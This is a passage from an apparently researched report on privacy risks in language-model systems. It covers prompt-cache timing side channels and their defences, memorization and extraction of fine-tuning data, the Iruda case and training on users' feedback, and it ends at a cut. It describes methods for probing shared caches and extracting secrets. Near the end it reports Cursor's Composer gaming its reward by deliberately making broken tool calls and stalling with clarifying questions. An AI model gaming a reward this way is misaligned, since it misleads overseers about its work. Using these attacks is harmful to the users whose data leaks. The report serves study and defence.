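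Some services reveal cache hits directly by reporting how many tokens came from the cache. Gu and colleagues couldn't detect DeepSeek's cache by timing, but its replies included this count. OpenAI and Microsoft report it too. DeepSeek gave each user a separate cache, so users could learn only about their own requests from the count.

### What a guess costs

Whether a cache is safe depends on what the observer wants to find out. Addagada distinguishes several goals that need very different numbers of requests. The request counts below are for a cache with 16-token blocks and a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens.

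| Goal | Requests needed | What the observer must already know |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct one block of unknown text | About $10^{83}$ | Nothing |
| Fill in an eight-digit account number on a known form | Up to $10^8$, or $10^4$ to $10^6$ if part of the number is known | The form's wording |
| Identify which of several prompts someone sent | One per candidate | The candidates |
| Confirm one value on a known form | 1 | The form and the value |
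| Check a list of people | One per person | The form and the list |

The first figure is so large because the observer has to get all 16 tokens right before seeing any sign of a match, and $152{,}000^{16}$ is about $10^{83}$. A cache that matches single tokens is much easier to attack because the observer can find the tokens one at a time. Trying every token in the vocabulary at each position would take at most $16 \times 152{,}000$, or about 2.4 million, requests for the same text. Good guessing greatly reduces this number. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier attacks that needed between 113 and 306 requests per token.

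Recent versions of vLLM no longer allow one-token blocks, which makes free text practically impossible to reconstruct. SGLang, another widely used program, still matches text in smaller units. But larger blocks don't stop someone from confirming a guessed value with a single request. If a bank's software always sends the model "Show transactions for account 12345678 in May" after the same long instructions, anyone who can send that text through the same cache can check whether somebody has just asked about that account. The man with the contract, whose reply started unusually fast, ran the same kind of check by accident.

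Free conversations rarely match in this way. A long chat constantly reuses its own history, but those cache hits come from the same person. Addagada considers forms, coding assistants and agents riskier because many of their prompts open with the same long passages. In a coding assistant, the shared passage may be confidential code.

Gu and colleagues noted that known templates might make extraction easier, and later tests support this. Yan and Zhang cached forms containing a patient's name and condition, and an observer searched 500 possible names and 500 conditions. On a 14-billion-parameter model, the observer recovered both in 59.4% of cases. On a 1.8-billion-parameter model, the rate was zero, because the smaller model processes prompts so fast that a cache hit saves hardly any time. Gu and colleagues had found no clear effect of model size on one company's service. *CacheSolidarity*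 (2026) attributes the strength of the timing signal to a combination of factors, including model size, the length of the shared opening, the hardware and the server's load.

### Busy servers

The "one request" entry in Addagada's table assumes that the observer can always tell a cache hit from a miss. Abu Bakar (2026) tested this in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, using a live vLLM server that was also handling real users' requests. With only that ordinary traffic, the effect size, which is the difference between the average hit and miss times divided by the spread of the timings, was 0.78. It fell to 0.21 when two programs sent extra requests in the background, and adding more programs made no detectable further difference.

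In a longer experiment, Abu Bakar measured the chance that a randomly chosen cache hit was faster than a randomly chosen miss. A value of 0.5 means the timings are useless for telling hits from misses. The value was 0.650 under ordinary traffic, fell to 0.531 when background requests overlapped with about 61% of the observer's probing time, and rose slightly to 0.574 when the overlap was nearly complete. Hits still occurred, but unpredictable queueing delays hid the time they saved.

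Abu Bakar does not call this a defence, because the signal never disappears completely and an observer can wait for a quiet hour. The collapse also occurred on a server with two graphics processors, where the effect size fell from 3.42 to 0.51, which is still a usable signal. Two small tests with SGLang were inconclusive, partly because that software shared the hardware with other work throughout.

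Even on a busy server, the order in which replies arrive can reveal what is in the cache. When several requests are waiting, SGLang can first serve the one whose opening matches the longest stretch of cached text. Yan and Zhang tested an attack that submits up to 50 guesses at once and checks which reply arrives first. With up to 10,000 guesses for each hidden word, it found the right one in 68 to 82% of cases, depending on the model.

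### Defences and their price

A separate cache for each user removes the leak, because a user's requests can then hit only that user's own entries. A single cache can achieve the same thing with a salt, a secret number $\sigma_p$ that the server derives for each user $p$ and mixes into the first hash, $h_0 = H(\sigma_p, \text{block}_0)$. Every later hash depends on the first, so identical prompts from two users have no hashes in common. Computing the salt takes about a millionth of a second, but the server has to process and store the same instructions again for every user.

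Separate caches slow responses more when different users' prompts share more text. Gu and colleagues expected separate caches to keep most of the benefit of caching, because different users seldom send prompts with the same long opening. Chu and colleagues found that this held for one set of multi-turn chats, where the reuse rate was 31% within a single user's requests and 9% between users. In a collection of task prompts, however, the rate was 0% within a single user's requests and 63% between users. Separate caches increased the time to the first token by 2 to 9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8 to 39% on a 70-billion-parameter model.

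Sharing only some cache entries is meant to avoid that slowdown. In the system that Chu and colleagues built, every new entry starts as private, and the server shares it only after a series of automatic checks finds nothing sensitive in it. The system handled up to 2.66 times as much traffic as fully separate caches. The checks can miss something sensitive, so a monitor also watches for suspicious patterns of reuse and makes the affected entry private again, though the entry can leak before that happens.

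Yan and Zhang propose disguising the timing instead. Their software counts how many different endings each user tries after the same sensitive opening. The server handles the first ending normally. From the second on, it still uses the cache but delays the start of the reply to match the time a cache miss would take, and delays the rest of the text by the same amount. On an 8-billion-parameter model, an ordinary first request took 150 milliseconds and a request during an attack took 418.

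The default setting leaves one guess undisguised, and one guess is enough to confirm a suspected account number. Yan and Zhang's argument that a single guess can't reveal an unpredictable secret holds for free text but not for this attack. A stricter setting prevents the attack by delaying every sensitive request, including innocent first visits, to about 417 milliseconds.

The table gives the highest success rate among Yan and Zhang's three attacks on the prompt cache for each of the four defences they tested on real servers. Addagada only simulated or estimated the other two defences.

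| Defence | Highest attack success | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | None | Measured |
| Separate caches | 1% | First token 44–46% slower on a 14-billion-parameter model | Measured |
| Salts | 0% | About the same | Measured |
| Partial sharing | 2% | Sensitive text loses all reuse between users | Measured |
| Disguised timing | 0.4% | Long delays, mainly for people who try many endings | Measured |
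| Salting only from the first private block | Not tested | First token after about 41 ms, against 33 ms with full sharing | Estimated |
| Clearing the cache after each session | 10–20% | Not measured | Simulated |

Addagada also simulated full salting, and the attack never succeeded, but Addagada presents that as a consequence of the cryptography rather than an experimental finding. Salting from the first private block looks like a good compromise because everyone could share the public instructions, but current software doesn't support it. Clearing the cache after each session is the closest equivalent to a reset, but in the simulation it failed in a tenth to a fifth of cases because the observer could probe during the session.

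Salts don't work for a semantic cache, which looks for similar questions instead of matching hashes. The operator has to give each user a separate collection of stored answers or disguise the timing there as well. Disguising the timing reduced the success rate of Yan and Zhang's attacks on their semantic cache to about chance, but it would not stop the colleague from receiving an answer written for somebody else.

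### Provider rules in late 2026

OpenAI doesn't share prompt caches between organizations or between processing regions. On GPT-5.6 and later models, an entry lasts at least 30 minutes by default, or 12 hours if the developer pays more. After each reuse, it lasts at least another 30 minutes. OpenAI may keep entries longer, up to 24 hours. Nobody outside the company can clear an entry early, but a developer can stop a request from creating one.

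The organization is often a company with customers of its own. If a clinic's booking app sends every patient's requests through one OpenAI account, the patients may share a cache. OpenAI lets the developer attach a separate key to each user's requests, and recommends this partly to stop users from probing for one another's prompts. The key is optional, but automatic caching on the newer models makes probing harder even without it. The cache generally reuses a prompt's opening only if it has at least 1,024 tokens, and only up to the end of an earlier message, so an observer has to match a whole message.

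Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, keeps caches separate between subscriptions and offers no way to opt out of caching. For GPT-5.4 and older models, it usually clears an entry after five to ten minutes without use, and always within an hour of its last use, unless the developer chooses 24-hour retention. For newer models, retention of up to 24 hours is the only option.

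According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, Claude's cache entries last five minutes or an hour, and Anthropic keeps them in memory and deletes them promptly when they expire. The five minutes restart whenever a request uses the entry. According to Clawdemy's *Cheatsheet*, a page from an independent course, requests can share a cache only within the same workspace (a subdivision of an organization) on Anthropic's own interface, and only within the same organization on Amazon's and Google's clouds.

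Some customers have a zero-data-retention agreement, under which the provider promises not to store their prompts after answering. On older models that offer both kinds of cache, OpenAI gives these customers the short-lived one by default and everyone else the 24-hour one. Anthropic allows prompt caching under such agreements, except for certain models.

Companies disagree about whether a cache counts as retention. *Is Implicit Caching Prompt Retention?* (Clark, 2025) reports that Google treats automatic caching as retention. OpenRouter, which published the article and passes requests on to many providers, does not. Clark argues that servers store only keys, values and a hash, not the text, and only briefly. But Clark concedes that recent work has challenged the belief that a prompt can't be recovered from its keys and values.

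### Expiry and the observer's notes

A prompt cache forgets. Unlike a memory store, it doesn't gather a user's remarks from March and April into one place, and an entry disappears within a day unless people keep using it. A busy server may discard it much sooner to free up space. Yan and Zhang model this by assuming that entries vanish at random at a constant rate $\lambda$, so an entry survives for a time $T$ with probability

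$$e^{-\lambda T}.$$

If entries last ten minutes on average, an entry has only a 5% chance of still being there at the end of a half-hour attack. Expiry is therefore an obstacle to recovering a long secret piece by piece, but it does little against a check that takes a single request.

An observer can keep a record of test results after the cache entries expire. Someone with access to a law firm's assistant could test every day whether anybody has used the standard form with a particular client's name. One hit shows only that someone used it recently, but a month of results could show when the client's case became urgent. Each test also creates or renews the entry, so the observer has to let it expire before testing again. If the service keeps entries for 24 hours, that allows less than one reliable test a day.

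Waiting a day also avoids the problem Gu and colleagues had with repeated measurements. In Abu Bakar's long experiment, a single comparison under ordinary traffic was right 69.5% of the time. If daily tests were as reliable and their errors independent, the majority of nine would be right 89.5% of the time about a lasting fact, such as whether the firm works on that client's case every day. Under the worst load in that experiment, the majority would be right only 56.2% of the time. If each user had a separate cache, the observer would detect only their own earlier requests, however many tests they ran.

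## What do models retain of the user data they are fine-tuned on?

What a model retains from fine-tuning on users' conversations doesn't expire, unlike prompt cache entries, and a reset restores it rather than erasing it. It also reaches everyone who uses the new model, whereas a personal memory store serves only its owner.

Fine-tuning compares a model's predictions with the tokens that actually come next in a text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more probable. Most of what the model learns this way is general, such as the usual tone of a refund email. Memorization occurs when the model also stores details of a particular text. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) call memorization unintended when those details don't help with the model's task.

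Researchers added one sentence, "My social security number is 078-05-1120", to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small model on the result. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first two to four digits, the model completed the number. Excessive training did not cause this, because they had stopped training when the model was best at predicting new text.

### Planted secrets and exposure

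Nobody can list every secret in millions of users' messages, so auditors plant their own. A canary is an invented record containing a known secret, which the auditor adds to the training data and later looks for in the model. To measure how well a model has retained it, Carlini and colleagues compare the secret with every other value that could have stood in its place. They sort these candidates by the probability the model gives them, with the most probable first, and define

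$$\text{exposure} = \log_2(\text{number of candidates}) - \log_2(\text{rank}).$$

Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on a support log that contains the line "Marta's pickup code is 4071". An auditor uses the model to rank all 10,000 possible four-digit codes as endings for that line, and 4071 comes 100th. Its exposure is then $\log_2 10{,}000 - \log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. Someone working down the ranked list would find the code in 100 attempts, compared with an average of about 5,000 for someone guessing without the model. If the code ranked first, its exposure would be at the maximum of $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.29$ bits.

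A code that was never in the training data is equally likely to have any rank in the list, so the chance that its exposure is at least $e$ is about $2^{-e}$. Half of all such codes score 1 or more by chance, and one in a hundred scores as high as Marta's. Auditors therefore plant dozens of canaries and report the median.

A model may not output a secret even when its exposure is high. In another test, Carlini and colleagues planted "The random number is 281265017". The number ranked first among a billion candidates, with about 15 times the probability of the runner-up. Yet the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so always choosing the most likely next character would have given the wrong number from the first digit. A search that followed many partial answers at once recovered a planted nine-digit number in about 100,000 queries.

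An extraction rate counts only the secrets that testers get out of the model. They usually supply the text that came just before the secret and check whether the model continues correctly. Membership inference tests only whether a particular record was in the training data, often by checking whether the model gives it an unusually high probability. Researchers report its success as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen record from the training data scores higher than a randomly chosen record from outside it, which is 50% for guessing.

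These tests can count a good guess as memorization. A model may complete "Dear Mr Mül" with "Müller" without having seen the letter. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) therefore also gives a counterfactual definition, which compares how well models do on a record with and without it in their training data.

### Early extractions

Carlini and colleagues also looked for real secrets. The Enron emails, which a US regulator published during its investigation of the company, contain employees' credit card and Social Security numbers. The researchers trained a separate small model on the mail of each sender who had disclosed such a number. Within a few hours, they extracted three of the ten numbers they list.

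The result was more reassuring for Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails. It was trained on over a billion word sequences from the personal emails of millions of users. A canary that appeared only once left no measurable trace. One that appeared 10,000 times reached an exposure of about 10, still too low for the researchers to extract it. Each Enron model was trained on only a few megabytes, so a single number made up a far larger share of its training data.

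In 2021, another team that included Carlini extracted training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023) describes the method as generating text from the model and then using membership inference to pick out the passages it has copied. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that early attacks of this kind recovered hundreds of exact passages, some of them rare and sensitive. In later measurements, extraction consistently increased with model size and the number of times a passage occurred in the training data.

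### What makes a model retain more

Memorization rises steeply with repetition. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on an email-rewriting task with planted four-digit codes. On Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, codes that appeared eight times had a median exposure of about 4. Most codes that appeared 16 times reached the maximum exposure, and the model often reproduced them exactly.

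Training on the same data for several passes also counts as repetition. In an experiment by Carlini and colleagues, one canary had an exposure of 3 after the first pass and 8 after the third. Exposure stopped rising once the model stopped improving on new text, so a model has memorized about as much as it will by the time it has learned its task.

Unusual strings are easier to memorize. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) planted several kinds of canary in the training data of a model with about a billion parameters. Those that ended in rare tokens leaked the most, while the other kinds leaked significantly only after 16 repetitions. User data contains many similar strings, such as surnames, street names and account numbers, though the experiment covered a model's original training, not fine-tuning.

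How strongly a model memorizes a secret can depend on how often other secrets appear in its training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to classify questions from bank customers, with codes planted in the training data. When every code appeared four times, the median exposure, a measure of memorization, was 3.36. When the data also contained codes repeated more often, the median for the codes that appeared four times rose to 13.29, the maximum. A customer whose data appears only a few times may be safe in one training set and exposed in another, depending on what other customers typed.

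### Recognizing a person without any of their records

User data usually contains many texts from each person, which share a style, favourite topics and perhaps an email signature. Kandpal and colleagues tested whether an outsider could use this to tell if someone's data was in a fine-tuning set. The attacker has none of the training texts, only other texts $x_1, \dots, x_m$ by the same person. For each one, the attacker compares its probability under the fine-tuned model, $p_\theta$, with its probability under a reference model, $p_{\text{ref}}$, that never trained on this person's data, and averages the results:

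$$\hat T = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{p_\theta(x_i)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_i)}.$$

A high score means that fine-tuning made this person's way of writing more probable. Like the solver that counts faint hints, the method gathers a little evidence from each text.

| Fine-tuning data | Number of "users" | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 136 senders | 88% |
| News articles | 2,839 websites | 66% |
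| Reddit comments | 5,194 commenters | 56% |

Kandpal and colleagues prove that, if the models capture their training data perfectly, the average score is at most the person's share of the data multiplied by a measure of how much their writing differs from everyone else's. There were few Enron senders and their emails were distinctive, so both factors were large.

With a single email, the attack reached an AUROC of 73% on the Enron data, but the attacker could rarely be sure whether any one person's data was in the fine-tuning set. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of people whose data was not in the set, the attack detected only 4.4% of those whose data was. At a 5% false positive rate, it detected 27.9%. Such attacks matter most when being in the set is itself sensitive, as with a model that a hospital fine-tunes only on data from patients with a rare disease.

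Repeating a short phrase in all of someone's texts makes it easier to tell whether a model was fine-tuned on them. When Kandpal and colleagues added the same ten tokens to every comment by certain Reddit users, the AUROC for detecting those users rose from 56% to 65%. Limiting each person's contribution made detection harder. For news sources with an added phrase, the AUROC fell from 77% with 100 documents each to almost chance with five, but few companies have enough users to discard that much data. Stopping fine-tuning early helped little, since the attack on the news model reached 95% of its final AUROC after 5% of the fine-tuning.

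Model size made almost no difference here, with an AUROC of 65.8% for a model with 125 million parameters and 65.3% for one with 1.3 billion. Even a small model can learn how a person writes, though a larger one can store more exact passages.

### Secrets in the question and secrets in the answer

Repetition explains much less of what a model retains when the position of a secret in the training example varies. In chat fine-tuning, the user's message is the input and the assistant's reply is the target, which the model learns to produce. Schwarzschild and colleagues put a secret code in every target but varied whether the input also contained it. They then hid the code from the input and measured its exposure.

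| Was the code in the training input? | GPT-OSS-20B, bank questions (ceiling 13.29) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, screenshots (ceiling 14.29) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Below 1.2 after 64 appearances | 1.39 after 128 appearances |
| No | At the ceiling by 16 appearances | At the ceiling by 4 appearances |

When the input contained the code, the models learned to copy it. When given a different code in the input, GPT-OSS-20B produced the new one every time. When the input didn't contain the code, the models could predict it only by associating it with the customer's name and the other details. Results were generally in between when the input contained the code in a disguised form, such as binary.

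If a user types an order number and the reply repeats it, fine-tuning mostly teaches the model to copy from the prompt, so ordinary chat logs should leak less than the number of repetitions suggests. The risk is greatest when the reply contains a detail that the prompt doesn't, such as a fact from a memory store that was left out of the training copy of the prompt. A company would create the same risk by removing personal details from users' messages but missing them in the replies.

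The opposite case, in which personal details appear only in the input, is common in medical work. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models on 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries, with the follow-up plan as the target output. They then gave each model the 50 tokens before a patient's or doctor's name and checked whether it continued with the right name.

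Llama 3.2 1B produced one correct name before fine-tuning and one after. When it was also given the first letter, its correct completions rose from 25 to 91, but they covered only 15 different names both times. For the larger Llama 3.1 8B, correct completions with the first letter fell from 83 to 48. The models got names right before they had seen any of the records, presumably because they could often guess a common name from its first letter. Without the comparison to results from before fine-tuning, all 48 of the larger model's correct completions would have looked like memorization.

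The fine-tuned 1B model gave the true names a much higher probability than the original model did, so it retained something that the extraction test mostly missed. How often a name occurred in the records explained less than 24% of the variation in how often the model produced it. Names in document headers were among the most frequent, but the models memorized them only when the researchers made each training adjustment about ten times larger.

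### Small adapters and reinforcement learning

Szep and colleagues used a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional numbers, called an adapter. The best-known version is LoRA. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found that LoRA fine-tuning remains "highly resistant" to data extraction, even under a looser definition of memorization. By contrast, a comparison cited in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) found that training only the model's final layer carries the highest risk of memorization.

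Szep and colleagues extracted few names from some models, which fits this. But even a small adapter typically contains millions of numbers, so it isn't too small to hold users' details. When Szep and colleagues made theirs eight times larger, the number of correct completions stayed the same, but they covered more people.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rewards the better ones, and training makes similar answers more probable, so the model isn't trained to reproduce a user's text. A 2024 study cited in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* found minimal evidence that models memorize the data used in reinforcement learning, although they often retained text memorized in earlier fine-tuning.

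*Behavioral Canaries* (2026) tested whether an auditor could detect that an operator had used private documents in reinforcement learning. A planted string of ten random tokens did barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.537. Canaries designed to change the model's behaviour through the reward reached 0.756. With at most 10% false alarms, the random string caught 10% of violations and the behavioural canaries caught 67%. These figures are rough, because each condition had only 30 trained models or runs, but they suggest that an auditor who searches only for exact text could miss training on user feedback.

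### Comparing a model before and after an update

Companies release new versions of their models regularly, and the difference between two versions reflects the data that the company added or removed. Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Information Leakage of Updates to Natural Language Models*, showed how to read that difference. For a phrase of tokens $t_1 \dots t_n$, they add up how much the probability of each token rose between the old model $M$ and the new model $M'$:

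$$DS = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[ M'(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1}) - M(t_i \mid t_1 \dots t_{i-1}) \big].$$

If one word's probability rises from 2% to 60%, it adds 0.58 to this differential score. A five-token phrase can score at most 5. Common phrases score near zero because both models already assign them similarly high probabilities. An attacker builds phrases token by token and keeps the highest-scoring ones, without needing to know in advance what the new data is about.

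In one test, researchers trained a model on 20 million tokens of Reddit comments, then retrained it with 940 messages from a newsgroup on Middle East politics added. The phrase "Turkey searched an American plane" occurred six times in the new messages and never in the old data. Starting from the word "Turkey", a search that compared the two models ranked the phrase second, while a search that used only the new model didn't find it among the top 10,000 results.

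Adding public data to the update didn't hide the private data in it. For a planted phrase that made up one token in 100,000, the differential score stayed at about 3.03 whether the company added none or as much as the original training set. Continuing to train the old model on new data leaked more than retraining from scratch, with scores of 3.25 to 3.56. Phrases made of rare words were the easiest to recover.

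Honouring a deletion request can expose the person who made it. If a user asks a company to delete her messages and the company releases a model retrained without them, anyone who kept the old version can compare the two and try to work out what was removed.

The attack requires access to both versions and the probabilities they give to any word. Most commercial services reveal much less, and Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues found that showing only the few most probable tokens reduced the leak. But if a company fine-tunes a public model on its own emails, any employee who can query the new model in enough detail can run the attack, because the old model can be downloaded. The attack by Kandpal and colleagues makes this kind of comparison, using the public model from before fine-tuning as its reference.

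### Does earlier data fade?

Models generally get worse at reproducing earlier training data as training continues. When Carlini and colleagues tracked one canary during training, its exposure jumped each time the model saw it and tended to drift down in between. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) found the same tendency in standard image, speech and language models, but also showed that a model can memorize data forever in the worst case. They suggest that examples seen early in a very large training run may gain some privacy at the expense of later ones. User conversations are often introduced late, in fine-tuning, so they may get less of this protection.

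How much an early example fades depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. Schwarzschild and colleagues put eight appearances of each code into different parts of the bank fine-tuning. They tested a constant learning rate and the common practice of shrinking it towards the end.

| Part of training with the code | Median exposure, constant rate | Median exposure, shrinking rate |
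|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

The latest codes were the most exposed when the learning rate was constant, but the earliest were the most exposed when it shrank during training, because the late adjustments were too small for the model to retain much from them. An operator therefore can't assume that a user's data is safe just because it came early.

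Further training on other data can hide an earlier round of training from someone who compares versions of a model. When Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues trained their updated model again on public data and compared only the first and last versions, the score of the planted phrase fell from 3.27 to 0.26. Forgetting also slows down. In *FOREVER* (2026), a small model trained on a series of tasks got worse at old ones about seven times faster at first than later. That experiment measured skill at tasks, not recall of secrets, but if secrets fade the same way, the last traces could remain for a long time.

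User data can also seem to fade from a model and then return. Further training on data unrelated to a user can't add information about that user, by the data processing inequality, but it can make information already in the weights easier to extract.

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested this with three models that had partly memorized the Enron emails, which have long been public, in their original training. They chose 200 employees whose addresses didn't follow an obvious pattern from their names. Then they used reinforcement learning to train the models on 1,052 short factual questions, such as when a little-known person was born. This training data contained no email addresses. They asked the models for the 200 addresses before and after the training, and also asked them to list any email addresses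 they could.

| Model | Of 200 addresses, recalled before | Recalled after | Real addresses listed unprompted, before | Listed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 | 27 | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 | 74 | 50 | 83 |

As a check for lucky guesses, Qwen3-8B was also asked for the addresses of 100 fictional employees, and it never produced one at any stage of training. About 82% of the addresses that DeepSeek-V3.1 listed were real, both before and after reinforcement learning. Its refusal rate didn't change either, so greater willingness to answer doesn't explain its gains. The gains are best cases because the table uses the point in training at which each model recalled the most. The study also covers only one company's email addresses. Still, someone who checked DeepSeek-V3.1 for leaks before the reinforcement learning would have missed more than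 half of the addresses it later gave.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also bring out data from a model's earlier training. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues showed that specially constructed training data could do this. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) reports the same effect with natural data and calls it "assisted memorization". It recommends that privacy audits cover everything a model has ever trained on, not only the latest stage. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and recovered pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. If one company trains a model on users' data, another company's fine-tuning may therefore bring that data out.

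### Iruda

In the winter of 2020–21, the Seoul startup Scatter Lab released Iruda, a Facebook Messenger chatbot that played a 20-year-old college student. Scatter Lab had used two of its other apps, Text At and Science of Love, to collect people's private messages from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app, and had developed Iruda with them. The chatbot attracted more than 750,000 users in less than a month, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*, and soon caused an outcry with racist and homophobic remarks.

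In January 2021, users of Science of Love protested that their personal KakaoTalk conversations, including real names, seemed to have leaked, according to Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* Their reports were not a controlled test. A leaked name also doesn't prove that the model memorized it, because a chatbot's software can pick real messages from a stored collection. Verdict reports that training data with names also ended up on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, in a separate disclosure that didn't involve the chatbot.

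South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission opened an investigation on 12 January and announced its decision on 28 April. It found that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 people, an average of more than 15,000 each, without precautions such as deletion or encryption, according to Asia Economy's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The data included information about 200,000 children under 14.

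The commission found eight violations of South Korea's privacy law. According to *South Korean AI chatbot developer fined for illegally collecting personal data* (Lee, 2021), the company had collected personal information without consent and used it for purposes it had not stated. Both would have been violations even if the model had retained none of the data.

The commission ordered Scatter Lab to correct its practices and pay 103.3 million won, about $92,900 at the time, or roughly 15 US cents for each person whose messages it had used. Asia Economy reported that the company had said in January that the consent it obtained posed no legal problem, while users demanded that it destroy all the KakaoTalk data. Some of them prepared a class action. The Seoul Eastern District Court ruled on 12 June 2025, and Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* lists the case as under appeal.

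## How does training on accepted outputs carry user knowledge into the next model?

Scatter Lab trained Iruda on messages that people had written to one another. An AI company can also train on what people type to its own model and on how they react to the answers. An accepted output is an answer that a user kept, used or approved. If the company rewards its model for producing similar answers, the next model starts with what this one learned from today's users.

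Write $\theta_g$ for the $g$-th checkpoint, which every reset restores while that checkpoint is in service. Meanwhile the operator collects queries, answers and reactions into a dataset $D_g$ and trains on it:

$$\theta_{g+1} = \text{train}(\theta_g, D_g).$$

Training on accepted outputs has the same form as the update rule for a system that learns during use, but with longer steps. Once the operator installs the new checkpoint, every episode starts from a model that earlier users helped to train, even if no memory carries over between episodes.

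### Cursor's Tab model

Cursor is a code editor with built-in AI. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, Cursor's Tab model predicts the next edit and may suggest it, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing Tab. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jain (2025) explains how Cursor trains the model on which suggestions programmers accept and reject.

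In Jain's simplified example, Cursor wants the model to make a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the average reward for making the suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted earns 0.15 on average, and one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does best by making no suggestion in the second case. The actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to further suggestions.

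Training then changes the weights in the direction that raises the average reward $J$. For an input $x$ (the programmer's code) and a suggestion $a$ with reward $R$, that direction is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x)\, R(x,a)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ is the probability that the model makes suggestion $a$. The formula holds only if the suggestions came from the model that Cursor is training. After each update the old data no longer fits, so Cursor has to put the new version in front of users and collect their reactions again. One round takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 rounds a day. A programmer who rejects suggestions all morning could be working by the afternoon with a model that has trained on those rejections.

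The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes under the same conditions, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, and most of the gain came from leaving out suggestions that people didn't want.

### A new Composer every five hours

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands on request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the process. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Software turns the users' responses into rewards, training adjusts all the model's weights, and Cursor runs its own tests on the new version before releasing it. A cycle takes about five hours, so up to 33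 could run in a week.

The company ran an A/B test, giving different versions of Composer 1.5 to different groups of users at the same time. With the trained version, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to judge how reliable these modest gains are.

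Composer also found ways to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making a broken call on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor fixed this by counting such calls as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the model's edits, and Composer learned to put off risky ones by asking clarifying questions. This would have sharply reduced the number of edits if staff had not noticed it through monitoring and changed the reward.

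Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users than in a simulation, because people trying to finish their work will complain. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. That condition is the weak point, because a bug that nobody notices stays in the code, and a measure of how long edits last will count it as a success. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry applies here, because the model trains on its inspectors' approval even when they have missed a mistake.

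It is unclear whether the five-hour loop was still running in October 2026. For a later version, Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent deletes a feature from a codebase, and the model has to rebuild it and is rewarded based on automatic tests. Such tasks need no live users, but a company can easily combine them with training on user feedback.

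According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor may store and train on users' code, prompts and editor actions unless Privacy Mode is on. Cursor's *Privacy and data* adds that Privacy Mode is on by default for team members, and that an administrator can stop them from switching it off. The training data therefore comes mostly from people outside companies that pay for team accounts, though the results reach everyone who uses the model.

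### One bit and the text around it

An accept-or-reject decision carries at most one bit. If a programmer accepts a quarter of the suggestions, each decision carries at most 0.81 bits on average, so 100 suggestions a day yield at most 81 bits. That would be enough to encode one of the 67-bit profiles in the experiment by Kaneko and colleagues. In practice the decisions depend mostly on whether the code was right and reveal little about the programmer's age or income.

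The training example contains far more than the decision. Let $X$ be what the user sent, $A$ the answer and $R$ the reaction. Then

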